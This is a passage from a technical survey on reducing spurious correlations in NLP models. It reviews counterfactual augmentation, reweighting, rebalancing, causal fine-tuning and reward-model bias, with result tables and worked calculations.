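The search found 32 causal words in the film reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were causal. Wang and Culotta then trained logistic regression, another simple word-based classifier, and tested it on Kaushik and colleagues' reviews.

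| Twins added to the training data | Original reviews | Revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 61.5% |
| Automatic, using words found by the search | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Automatic, using 282 words chosen by people | 77.3% | 85.7% |
| Written by people | 81.8% | 86.9% |

Producing a list of words takes much less work than rewriting 1,707 reviews, and using the list gave nearly the same accuracy on the revised reviews. Most of the benefit came from the first hundred words. The trends were similar for an LSTM, a small neural network.

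Wrong labels are a more likely cause of the lower accuracy on original reviews than Wang and Culotta's explanation, the loss of correlations that still hold there. Replacing one or two words in a long review may leave it as positive as before, but the procedure flips the label anyway. The human-written counterfactuals also broke such correlations, and accuracy did not fall.

The automatic twins also weakened the correlations without removing them. In the Kindle reviews discussed earlier, the weight on "free" only went from −1.41 to −0.92, because a text without any listed causal word gets no twin. Suppose 80 of 100 reviews containing "free" are negative, and half of each group get twins. The combined data then have 90 negative and 60 positive reviews with the word, so 60% of them are still negative.

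### Comparison with the same amount of ordinary data

A larger training set usually helps whatever it contains, so an augmented set should be compared with an equal number of ordinary examples. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) made this comparison with RoBERTa in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. They trained separate versions of the model on Kaushik and colleagues' 8,300 augmented sentence pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 original pairs from the augmented set. They then tested each version on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources of text.

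Adding counterfactual examples to the 1,700 originals helped, but no more than adding ordinary pairs did. One reason may be that minimal edits repeat most of the original's wording. The counterfactually augmented set had only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences as the ordinary set. On a challenge set that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis without changing the correct label, the model trained with counterfactual examples was less accurate than both the model trained on the originals alone and the one trained with added ordinary pairs.

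These results are compatible with Kaushik and colleagues' finding that counterfactual examples helped on edited text and on sentiment data from other sources, since Huang and colleagues tested unedited sentence pairs. But if editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, as an earlier study of such data found, there is little reason to pay for edits as general training data.

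### What the edits leave unchanged

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute these mixed results to how varied the edits are. For example, given the premise that a lady's two children are eating a pizza, an editor can turn the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every editor changes the verb, number words occur equally often with each label and appear as uninformative about the label as a spurious attribute.

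Their theory uses linear regression. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and it shifts both a genuine set of features $x_r$ and a spurious set $x_s$:

$$x_r = y\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

Ordinary training uses both the genuine feature $x_r$ and the spurious feature $x_s$, since both predict the label $y$. A complete edit flips the label and moves $x_r$ from $y\mu_r$ to $-y\mu_r$, but leaves $x_s$ unchanged. Across the originals and their edited copies, $x_s$ is then uncorrelated with the label, so it gets a weight of zero without anyone having to identify it. But if the edits change only some of the genuine features, the others are also uncorrelated with the label and get a weight of zero.

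Let $a$ be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change, measured as $\|\mu_{r1}\|^2 / \|\mu_r\|^2$, where $\mu_{r1}$ is the edited part of $\mu_r$. Suppose the genuine and spurious signals each have length 1, as does the standard deviation of the noise. In test data where $x_s$ no longer depends on the label, the mean squared differences from the ideal model's output are

$$\text{ordinary training: } \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{training with twins: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

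Complete edits ($a = 1$) bring the error to zero. Edits that cover a fifth of the signal give an error of 1/3, twice that of ordinary training, and the break-even point is one half. (The published threshold is 0.767, but the definitions in the paper lead to one half.)

To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 700 original examples and 700 edited versions that all used one type of edit, then tested it on examples made with other types. They fine-tuned the comparison model on 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs.

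| Training data | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number words changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Twins with words replaced | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Twins with words inserted | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Twins with phrases replaced | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved performance on that type but reduced it on the others. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that includes many word replacements, did less harm. The pattern also depends on the task. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, training on word replacements raised accuracy on examples with changed number words from 61.0% to 70.8%.

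Pairing balances whatever editors leave unchanged but not the words they add, so edits can also strengthen an existing correlation. For example, an editor can turn an entailment into a contradiction by adding "not". Contradiction was already the most common label among SNLI hypotheses with a negation word, and the twins made it more common. Accuracy on MNLI examples that contain a negation word but aren't contradictions fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with twins. The twins also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment.

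The benefit also shrank with more data and a better model. On MNLI, counterfactual examples beat ordinary ones only when the training set had fewer than about 2,000 examples. BERT scored 60.2% with the full augmented set and 59.7% with ordinary data, while RoBERTa, which had more pretraining, scored 70.0% and 73.8%. A better-pretrained model can apparently learn from rare but useful patterns in ordinary data, so it gains less from minimal edits. Given this trend, the gains on older classifiers may not carry over to current models, which are far larger than any Joshi and He tested.

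### More varied edits

The obvious remedy is to vary the edits. Joshi and He found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit, one at a time, while keeping the number of examples at 1,400. They suggest having a generative model fill in different masked parts of each text, then asking people to label the results. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) proposes making larger edits instead of minimal ones. *PairCFR* (2024) changes the training method, using contrastive learning on each original example together with its counterfactual.

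More varied edits cover more of the genuine attributes, but editors may still favour certain words when they write for a given label. Counting the words that each kind of edit introduces, by label, would show this before training.

### Edits aimed at a named attribute

If the practitioner already knows which attribute to remove, counterfactual examples that keep the original label avoid much of this trouble, because the genuine attributes stay correlated with the label. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to clinical notes. Hospitals often send patients with a given condition to particular caregivers, so a caregiver's writing style can predict the diagnosis. To break this link, the method generates the note that each of the other caregivers would have written about the same patient and gives it the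 same diagnosis.

A naive imitation of style can add false facts. Suppose one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that learns this caregiver's "style" from the notes alone may insert invented blood pressure readings into other patients' notes. Feder and colleagues therefore match patients on medications, laboratory results and similar records. They use the matches in two ways:

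- A language model rewrites a text in the style of matched texts that have the desired attribute.
- A calculation borrowed from economics, difference-in-differences, works on numerical representations of the notes. It takes a matched patient whose discharge summary was written by the other caregiver, computes how that summary differs from the same patient's earlier progress note, and adds the difference to the first patient's earlier note.

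The second method assumes that switching to a given caregiver would change the notes of similar patients in the same way. Both methods assume that the records include everything that affects both the choice of caregiver and the text.

The main experiments used PubMedBERT, a medical version of BERT, trained on notes from the MIMIC-III hospital database and tested on data from elsewhere. For detecting clinical conditions, adding the difference-in-differences twins raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8. Reweighting and invariance penalties such as IRM helped less. Simply asking a language model for more examples gave the best results on notes like the training data but the smallest improvement on data from elsewhere.

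A second experiment used restaurant reviews and a logistic regression classifier. The researchers selected reviews so that mentioning the food correlated with the rating, then had a language model rewrite them as a more talkative or less talkative reviewer might have.

| Method | Ordinary data | Data with the planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85% | 64% |
| Reweighting | 84% | 68% |
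| Extra examples from a language model | 80% | 62% |
| Twins based on matched reviews | 84% | 75% |

Rewriting a clinical note can also change a fact that the diagnosis depends on. *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration* (2025) proposes having a small medical model mark the terms that the larger rewriting model must leave unchanged.

### When twins need less data than reweighting

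Reweighting can remove the same correlation without generating any text. It multiplies each example's loss by

$$w = \frac{P(y)\,P(c)}{P(y, c)},$$

where $y$ is the label and $c$ the attribute, so rare combinations count for more. With unlimited data it leads to the same classifier as perfect twins. With limited data, large weights make it unstable, as they do in propensity weighting.

Suppose the label and the attribute each take two equally common values and agree in 99% of examples. The 1% that disagree get a weight of 50, and the others get about 0.5. The average squared weight, $D$, is about 25, so 1,000 weighted examples are about as informative as 40 unweighted ones. Counterfactual twins don't have this problem, because every example can supply the missing combination.

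Feder and colleagues compare upper bounds on the gap between the error in training and the error on data without the correlation. Leaving out smaller terms, the bounds are

$$\text{reweighting: } \sqrt{\frac{2D\log(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad \text{twins: } \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}} + \Delta,$$

where $N$ is the number of examples, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $\Delta$ measures how far the generated texts are from true counterfactuals. (The published definition of $D$ has the two distributions the other way round. It could then never exceed 2 in this example and would miss the problem.)

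The first bound shrinks to zero with more data, but $\Delta$ remains no matter how many texts are rewritten. Twins are therefore most attractive when the correlation is strong, data are scarce and the rewrites are good. Since these are only upper bounds, they can't be used to predict which method will do better in a given case. In simulations where edits covered on average only a fifth of the required distance, twins still beat reweighting under strong correlations. But those edits all moved in the right direction, and a language model's faulty edits may not.

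### Twins written by language models

Most recent work uses language models to write the counterfactual examples, but often still trains small classifiers on them. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang and colleagues used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to write counterfactual examples in six languages, then trained a multilingual version of BERT on them. With training data in all six languages, adding these examples raised accuracy on English sentence pairs by 1.2 to 2.4 points and lowered it on Swahili ones by 1.3 to 3.8. On topic classification, English gained 1 to 4 points and Swahili lost 2 to 8. The topic scores are all multiples of 1/99, so each point probably represents one test sentence.

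Wang and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to faulty counterfactual examples. An edit may change a classifier's prediction without changing the text's true topic, in which case the edited text enters the training data with the wrong label. Removing unedited copies and texts in the wrong language improved the overall results.

In *MACRO*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on counterfactual examples it had written itself. They first used DPO to teach the model to change its own prediction by making small edits to a text. For each text, they marked as preferred the edit that best combined a changed prediction with few changes to the wording. They then fine-tuned the original model to classify topics in seven languages, with and without the counterfactual examples.

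| Training data | News and general topics (SIB200) | Bible verses (TAXI1500) |
|---|---|---|
| No twins | 92.5% | 76.9% |
| Twins from prompting alone | 91.8% | 75.2% |
| Twins from the model trained with DPO | 93.1% | 77.2% |

The weaker twins lowered accuracy by 0.7 and 1.7 points, or 0.8% and 2.2% in relative terms. The better twins raised it very little, by about nine correct answers out of 1,428 on SIB200 and three out of 777 on TAXI1500, as estimated from the increments between scores. Because the test texts resemble the training texts, the experiment measures ordinary accuracy and doesn't show whether the twins removed a spurious correlation. The experiment used Gemma 3, a text generator, as a classifier.

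In *CoffeQA*, Kehelella and Dutta (2026) distilled large question-answering models into small ones that write their own answers, using 16 to 256 training examples. To make a counterfactual version of an example, GPT-4o-mini replaced the answer with another of the same type, such as a different person or date, and edited the passage to make the new answer correct. The question stayed the same, so a small model that ignored the passage couldn't get both versions right.

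The method keeps a twin only if the teacher model uses the edited passage. For question $Q$, edited passage $C'$ and new answer $A'$, it computes

$$\frac{L(A' \mid Q, C')\,/\,L(A' \mid Q)}{\text{F1} + \delta},$$

where $L$ is the teacher's loss on the new answer, F1 measures the word overlap between the teacher's own answer and $A'$, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low score means that the teacher gives the new answer and that the passage makes it much easier to predict.

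Training on half originals and half counterfactual twins worked better than training on the same total number of originals. With standard distillation, the mix raised average F1 on five datasets from 66.4 to 69.3 for a T5 student with 220 million parameters, and from 66.2 to 67.7 for a Qwen2.5 student with 1.5 billion. On test passages whose answers had been replaced, it raised the scores from 66.7 to 69.6 for T5 and from 49.2 to 53.6 for Qwen2.5. These second gains are more direct evidence that the students relied more on the passage and less on memorized knowledge, though the test edits closely resemble the training edits.

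The choice of originals makes the size of the gain hard to interpret. Both methods used the examples the teacher was least certain about, and Kehelella and Dutta found that such examples can make distillation much worse. The twins replaced half of them, so part of the improvement may come from fewer difficult examples. Replacing that half with easier originals would test this. The students are also small and their answers are short, so the experiment doesn't show whether twins would change how a large model writes longer text.

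## Reweighting, rebalancing and abstracting the training data

Practitioners can often break a spurious correlation by reweighting the existing examples, rewriting only as many as necessary, or replacing the misleading details with neutral symbols before training. None of these methods requires writing a counterfactual version of every example.

### Inverse-propensity weights

Propensities can weight the training loss as well as estimate an effect. If an attribute takes $K$ values, an example with label $y$ and attribute value $c$ gets the weight

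$$w = \frac{1}{K\,P(c \mid y)}.$$

Within each label, every value of the attribute then has the same total weight. *Towards Robust Text Classification* (Zhou and Zhu, 2024) gives the number of MNLI training pairs with and without a negation word. These counts produce the following weights for contradictions and entailments.

| Pairs | Number | Share of that label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, with negation | 11,158 | 16.3% | 3.1 |
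| Contradiction, without negation | 57,498 | 83.7% | 0.60 |
| Entailment, with negation | 1,521 | 2.2% | 22.6 |
| Entailment, without negation | 67,376 | 97.8% | 0.51 |

Before weighting, 88% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions. After weighting, 50% are, so the word alone no longer predicts which of the two labels is correct.

The drawback is that an entailment with a negation word counts 44 times as much as one without. Labelling errors make this worse, because they tend to fall in the rare cells. If annotators had mislabelled 1% of the contradictions containing negation as entailments, the roughly 110 errors would make up 7% of the rare cell, and each would carry a weight of 22.6.

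The weights $P(y)P(c)/P(y,c)$ from the previous section also remove the correlation, but they give the rare cell a weight of only 4.2, because they keep the share of data with negation words at 9% instead of raising it to half. The effective sample size of the 137,553 pairs, calculated the same way, is then about 121,000, compared with about 20,000 under the larger weights. The larger weights make sense mainly when accuracy on the rare group matters more than overall accuracy.

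### When balancing the label and the attribute backfires

Either kind of weight can introduce a new error. On the invented forum, balancing toxicity against the identity word brings the toxicity rate to 22% with and without the word, as intended. But the weighted rate is lower with the word than without it both among insulting comments (80% versus 96%) and among the others (2% versus 11%). A classifier that recognises insults would therefore learn that the identity word makes a comment less toxic.

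The invariance penalties failed on the forum for the same reason. Insults and the word tend to occur together even among comments with the same label. Reweighting has the same effect as perfect twins only if the attribute carries no information about the rest of the text once the label is known. Balancing the word against insults instead of the label fixes this on the forum. An insulting comment then gets a weight of 0.5 with the word and 3 without it, and the word has no association with toxicity in either group. But this requires a record of which comments contain insults.

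Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that the effect of balancing depends on the causal graph. They trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in images with a coloured patch that correlated with the label. In this label-first setup, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 38.0% to 83.6%. When they added a second correlated attribute and didn't balance it, worst-group accuracy reached only 55.5%. When the colour depended jointly on the label and the attribute, worst-group accuracy was 0% even after balancing.

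Schrouff and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to predict helpfulness votes on Amazon reviews, a text-first task because the text influences the votes. They altered the spelling of common words to create a spurious association with the votes. On data without that association, balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to 39.9% and overall accuracy from 55.8% to 58.3%. They report a large drop in accuracy on the training distribution, from 65.8% to 57.4%, but that comparison is unfair because the 65.8% includes accuracy gained from the shortcut. Their theory still predicts that balancing will do worse than the best classifier that ignores the attribute. For text-first data, they recommend using the independence penalty proposed by Veitch and colleagues without balancing first.

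### Group-robust training and CCR

Group-robust training has the same goal but doesn't use a causal estimate. The best-known version, Group-DRO, minimises the loss on the combination of label and attribute where it is highest. It needs the attribute recorded for every training example, and it would treat a slur and a harmless identity word the same way. A less demanding version, DFR, retrains only the last layer on a small set of examples with recorded attributes.

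Zhou and Zhu's Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier (CCR) needs no such records. (The version at the NAACL conference is *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, 2025.) It trains BERT in four steps:

1. Fine-tune the whole model, with an added penalty on correlations between the 128 or 150 features that feed the last layer. The aim is to put spurious and genuine information into separate features.
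2. Divide each class into the examples that this model gets right and those it gets wrong. Treat the wrong ones as the minority that breaks the shortcut, and weight each group by the inverse of its size.
3. Freeze everything except the last layer. For each example, set one feature at a time to zero and see how much the probability of the correct label falls.
4. Retrain the last layer to classify correctly and to make those falls large.

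The third step uses the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient for the label (PNS). Nobody can observe this directly, but it has a lower bound:

$$\text{PNS}_j \ge \max\big[0,\; P(y \mid \text{all features}) - P(y \mid \text{feature } j \text{ removed})\big].$$

If removing a feature lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.9 to 0.3, the bound is 0.6. (The printed formula subtracts the probability of a wrong label after removal, which would reward features that make no difference. This is probably a misprint.) With $h$ features and an estimated group share $\hat p$, each example contributes

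$$\frac{1}{\hat p}\Big(\text{cross-entropy} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{h}\sum_{j}\log \text{PNS}_j\Big)$$

to the loss.

These counterfactuals measure a feature's effect on the model, and a shortcut has a large effect on the model too. In a typical contradiction, removing a "negation word" feature would lower the probability of the correct label, just as removing a genuine feature would. The bound drops to zero only in examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Selecting causal features therefore depends on the weights that give those examples more influence, and the weights depend on a guess about which examples those are. If the first model classifies 95 of 100 toxic comments correctly, the five errors get the same total weight as the other 95, whether a shortcut fails on them or they are mislabelled.

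Zhou and Zhu compared CCR with JTT and AFR, two other methods that give more weight to examples the first model handles badly. The table shows worst-group accuracy. In the Yelp data, low-rated reviews are usually in the style of Hemingway and high-rated ones in the style of Shakespeare. In the beer data, remarks about appearance accompany low palate ratings, and remarks about aroma accompany high ones.

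| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Yelp | Beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.4% | 67.9% | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| JTT | 69.3% | 72.6% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| AFR | 68.7% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| CCR | 70.7% | 75.2% | 88.7% | 93.0% |
| Group-DRO (recorded attributes) | 69.9% | 77.7% | – | – |
| DFR (small recorded set) | 70.1% | 74.7% | – | – |

Overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 90.0% on CivilComments and from 82.4% to 80.7% on MNLI. JTT or AFR, which use no counterfactuals, can also provide most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning on these two datasets. On the Yelp data, adding the counterfactual step to the other parts of CCR raised worst-group accuracy from 87.0% to 88.7%. The scores move in steps of about 0.4 points, so the increase is probably a difference of four reviews, and each result comes from a single training run.

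Practitioners can use CCR without naming the attribute, but they still have to choose its settings. The strength $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 to 3 across the datasets, and the best number of features also varied. It's hard to tell which settings work without some examples known to break the correlation.

### Rewriting until the attribute carries no information

Reweighting cannot add combinations of features that are missing from the data. If every answer in a set of questions is a famous person, no weighting will produce an example whose answer is an obscure person, so someone has to write one.

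Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2023) found that gender associations removed from a pretrained model can return during fine-tuning. They measured this with SEAT, which tests how strongly a model's representations link gender with concepts such as career and family. A score of zero means no link. One debiased version of BERT scored 0.14 before fine-tuning on film reviews and 0.38 after. Their method, *Causal-Debias*, was an early one to combine rewriting with fine-tuning. It swaps words such as "he" and "she", adds similar sentences from outside sources, and penalises differences in loss between the gender groups during fine-tuning. The resulting model scored 0.11, and its accuracy was 92.9%, about the same as ordinary BERT's 92.7%. The method requires lists of the relevant words, and SEAT doesn't measure whether the classifier treats reviews that mention men the same as reviews that mention women.

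Information gain-guided causal intervention debiasing (ICD) looks for the attributes itself and applies the idea to instruction-tuning data, which pair a request with a good answer. Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, require that a bias $B$ carry no information about the answer $Y$:

$$IG(Y, B) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid B) = 0,$$

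where $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty about the answer. The information gain equals the largest reduction in cross-entropy loss that a model can get from the attribute alone. On the forum it is 0.527 − 0.471 = 0.056. When it is zero, $P(Y \mid B) = P(Y)$, and the loss no longer rewards using the attribute by itself. (The forum after reweighting shows that the attribute can still mislead in combination with others.)

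Sun and colleagues also want every answer to be equally common, so they aim for equal counts of every answer at each value of the attribute. In an invented set of 500 positive and 500 negative reviews, a negation word occurs in 100 of the positive reviews and 300 of the negative ones. Adding a negation to 200 positive reviews, without changing their sentiment, gives 300 reviews of each sentiment with a negation and 200 of each without. Writing a twin for every review would take 1,000 edits.

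The procedure is as follows:

1. Fine-tune a model on the original data, and use an automatic method to identify the biases it has learned.
2. Count the answers for each value of each bias. Where there are too many possible answers to count, group them, for example into well-known and little-known people.
3. Use linear programming to find the smallest number of rewrites that evens out the counts.
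4. Have the language model rewrite those examples and check that the attribute has changed, with up to three attempts each. For example, it can replace "remembering" with "cannot forget" in a favourable film review.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the result.

The researchers used Llama 3.1-8B to rewrite examples where necessary in a 50,000-example set of sentence-pair, sentiment and question-answering data, then fine-tuned both Llama and Gemma 2-9B on the new set. The first two tests in the table resemble the training data. SNLI and MRPC are other datasets for the same tasks, and PAWS is the paraphrase counterpart of HANS, with pairs that share many words but often differ in meaning.

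| Test | Llama, ordinary data | Llama, ICD | Gemma, ordinary data | Gemma, ICD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| QQP (paraphrases) | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| SNLI | 71.2% | 75.2% | 63.6% | 65.8% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 75.3% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |

Sentiment and question answering scores changed by less than half a point. The gains are modest but consistent, and since Gemma learned from Llama's rewrites, one team could balance a dataset for others to use. Llama's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 44.7% to 52.8%, which is hard to attribute to balanced negation words or word overlap. The rewriting may have helped in some other way. An earlier rewriting method, Razor, gained less on HANS and slightly lowered the PAWS score,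 so not every kind of rewriting is enough. The same number of rewrites without balancing would be a better control.

ICD needs answers that can be sorted into a few groups, so Sun and colleagues left the open-ended conversations in their training set unchanged. Someone must also judge which attributes should carry no information about the answer. For example, a moderator's classifier trained on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments containing "idiot" would wrongly learn that the word is not evidence of toxicity.

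### Making a control code independent of the context

A related problem arises when users steer text generators with control codes, such as "short" or "long" placed before a news article to set the length of its headline. In training data, the article itself often indicates the length. Chai, Pryzant and colleagues (2022), in *FAST*, predicted from the article alone whether its headline was long or short with 73% accuracy, against 64% for always guessing "long". A BART model trained on these data followed the code in 89.6% of cases when the code matched the original headline's length, but in 64.1% when it didn't.

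The remedy is to make the attribute $a$ independent of the context $x$, so that $P(a \mid x) \approx P(a)$ and only the code indicates what to write. Chai and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In the first, they resampled the data with probabilities proportional to $1/P(a \mid x)$, which makes short headlines on "long-headline" articles more common. In the second, feedback-aware self-training (FAST), the model writes the missing outputs:

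1. Train a generator on the original data.
2. For each context, generate an output for every code other than the original one.
3. Discard outputs that a classifier (or, for headlines, a limit of 55 characters) finds inconsistent with their code.
4. Retrain on the original and generated outputs together.

| How often the output matches the code | Headlines | Sentences in paper reviews | Search adverts |
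|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 76.5% | 68.1% |
| Resampling | 79.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% |
| FAST | 82.5% | 87.1% | 80.5% |

Resampling removed the correlation at least as well as FAST on two of the three datasets, but generators trained on the resampled data followed the codes less well. Resampling repeats rare examples, which a model can memorise, and some of these are rare only because they are mislabelled. When Chai and colleagues drew 10,000 headlines without repeats, resampling helped more, raising the match rate from 71.9% to 74.2%.

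FAST needs its filter, which discarded 25% to 40% of the generated outputs. Without it, the match rate for headlines fell to 73%, below the rate for ordinary training. For reviews and adverts, the classifier that filtered the data also scored the results, so those scores may overstate FAST's benefit. Human judges of the adverts found a smaller improvement, from 52.1% to 58.4%, but they also rated FAST's language slightly better.

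FAST requires a named attribute, a reasonably accurate way to detect it, and contexts in which every value of the attribute makes sense. For example, if a paper's authors never replied to the reviewers, a review of it has no "rebuttal process" to describe, so a generator trained to describe one for every paper may invent it.

### Replacing events with letters

In reasoning tasks, a problem's entire subject matter can be the misleading attribute. A model may answer a logic puzzle about smoking and lung cancer using associations it has learned about smoking. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* introduces causality-aware post-training (CAPT), which removes the subject matter from such problems while keeping their logical structure.

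CAPT's causal graph is $E \rightarrow X \leftarrow S \rightarrow Y$. The events $E$ and the logical structure $S$ together produce the question $X$, but only the structure determines the answer $Y$. Events and structure can still correlate in the training data, for example if questions about smoking are usually answered "yes". CAPT removes this correlation in two steps. First, GPT-4o-mini, given two or three worked examples, identifies the events and replaces each with a placeholder, so that "husbands set the alarm" becomes "symbol 1 = 1". Software then assigns random capital letters to the placeholders, so that no letter becomes a clue to the answer. The model learns from the abstract questions, and every new question goes through the same conversion.

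The experiments fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on two sets of yes-or-no questions. PrOntoQA asks whether a conclusion follows from stated facts and rules, and CLadder asks formal questions about cause and effect. Each has three test sets, one with familiar events, one with events swapped to conflict with common sense, and one with random strings as names. All rows in the table use written-out reasoning.

| Model and training | PrOntoQA: familiar / swapped / random | CLadder: familiar / swapped / random |
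|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 86.5 / 80.3 / 80.5 | 70.0 / 71.2 / 72.4 |
| Qwen, 100 ordinary examples | 99.5 / 70.8 / 79.0 | 68.0 / 68.9 / 62.7 |
| Qwen, 100 CAPT examples | 87.5 / 82.5 / 81.0 | 76.0 / 78.0 / 69.4 |
| Qwen, 90% of the data, ordinary | 100 / 74.0 / 83.8 | 95.4 / 95.7 / 88.1 |
| Qwen, 90% of the data, CAPT | 99.5 / 93.0 / 96.8 | 93.1 / 94.6 / 88.6 |

On PrOntoQA, training on more ordinary data barely improved accuracy on the swapped events, while CAPT raised it by 19 points with the full data. This is good evidence that CAPT removed a shortcut. With 100 examples, CAPT also lowered accuracy by 12 points on familiar events, some of which the ordinary model presumably answered using the shortcut. On CLadder, familiar and swapped events were about equally hard from the start, so CAPT's advantage with 100 examples probably comes from making the questions simpler. That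 advantage disappeared with the full data.

The comparison with GPT-4o also favors the small model, because Qwen was fine-tuned on the task and a larger model rewrote every test question for it. Writing out its reasoning had already narrowed GPT-4o's gap between familiar and swapped events on PrOntoQA from 18 points to 6, so newer reasoning models may gain less from CAPT.

CAPT doesn't require anyone to list the spurious events, but someone must know that the names of events are irrelevant to the answer. They are irrelevant by design in a logic puzzle, but in toxicity detection or medical advice, replacing them with letters would remove the information the task depends on.

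### When nobody recorded the confounder

Sometimes the confounder is a property of the dataset that nobody recorded, such as the website each review came from. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*, try to correct for it using only one labelled dataset and the pretrained model. They compare two representations of each text, one from the frozen pretrained model ($R_0$) and one from the model during fine-tuning ($R_1$). Their argument rests on four main assumptions:

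- Whatever $R_0$ and $R_1$ have in common comes from a stable part of the text, $C$.
- A change of setting, such as a new mix of websites, affects only a spurious part of $R_1$.
- Surface features of the text, $\Phi$, affect the label only through $C$.
- A hidden confounder may link $\Phi$ to the label, but not $C$ to the label.

Under these assumptions, an average over $n$ texts from the dataset, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, approximates the label distribution under an intervention on the text:

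$$P(y \mid do(x)) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P\big(y \mid C(x), \Phi(x_i)\big).$$

The model keeps the stable part of a text, combines it with the surface features of many other texts, and averages the predictions. The text's own surface features can then influence the prediction only through $C$. A small network learns $C$ by producing similar outputs from $R_0$ and $R_1$, and another computes $\Phi$ from averaged word embeddings. The model averages over 20 random shuffles of $\Phi$ within each batch.

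The tests used BERT and Amazon and Yelp reviews. Inserted strings such as "amazon.xxx" created a correlation that held in 90% of the training data. The table shows F1 scores as the correlation weakens and then reverses. Guessing gives a score of about 50.

| Method | Holds in 90% of test data | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Weight averaging | 91.3 | 69.6 | 47.4 |
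| Causal Fine-Tuning | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| Stable part $C$ only | 91.1 | 66.8 | 42.3 |
| Surface features $\Phi$ only | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 |

Causal Fine-Tuning clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning once the correlation weakens, but in this test it does no better than guessing when the correlation is reversed. Weight averaging, which averages the model's weights from several points in training, does nearly as well without any causal assumptions. In another test, with altered spellings of "the" and "and", weight averaging did better than Causal Fine-Tuning, scoring 62.9 against 58.4 on reversed Yelp data. Yu and colleagues found that Causal Fine-Tuning overtook weight averaging by about a point or less when they made the planted signal four or eight times stronger. With around 7,000 training examples per class, Causal Fine-Tuning's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning became insignificant.

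The experiments don't confirm the causal explanation either. In the theory, surface features are the same in every setting, but in the tests they contained the planted shortcut. As printed, the training algorithm also pairs each text's $C$ with surface features from another text. Those features don't help predict the label, so a predictor trained on such pairs learns $P(y \mid C)$, not the $P(y \mid C, \Phi)$ that the formula requires. The gain over using $C$ alone may come from the random features acting as noise during training.

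Yu and colleagues present the graph as a guide to designing the method and don't claim that language follows it. Practitioners can use the method without a record of the confounder, but they need reason to believe that the pretrained model lacks the shortcut. When Yu and colleagues replaced the pretrained view with a second copy of the fine-tuned one, the score under reversal fell to 37.2, about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning.

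## Removing spurious preferences from reward models

A classifier that relies on a shortcut mislabels some texts, but the same fault in a reward model also affects the language model trained with it, which learns to write whatever the reward model scores highly.

### How a common attribute becomes a bonus

A reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another, applying the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to the difference between their scores. Training fits the scores to annotators' choices, regardless of why they made them.

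Suppose a model can see only whether an answer is structured as a list. It gives structured answers a bonus $b$ and all others zero. If both answers in a pair are structured, or neither is, the scores are equal and $b$ makes no difference. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a popular training set for reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one was structured. The average loss on those pairs is

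$$-0.655\,\ln\sigma(b) - 0.345\,\ln(1-\sigma(b)),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(b) = 0.655$, so $b = \ln(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$.

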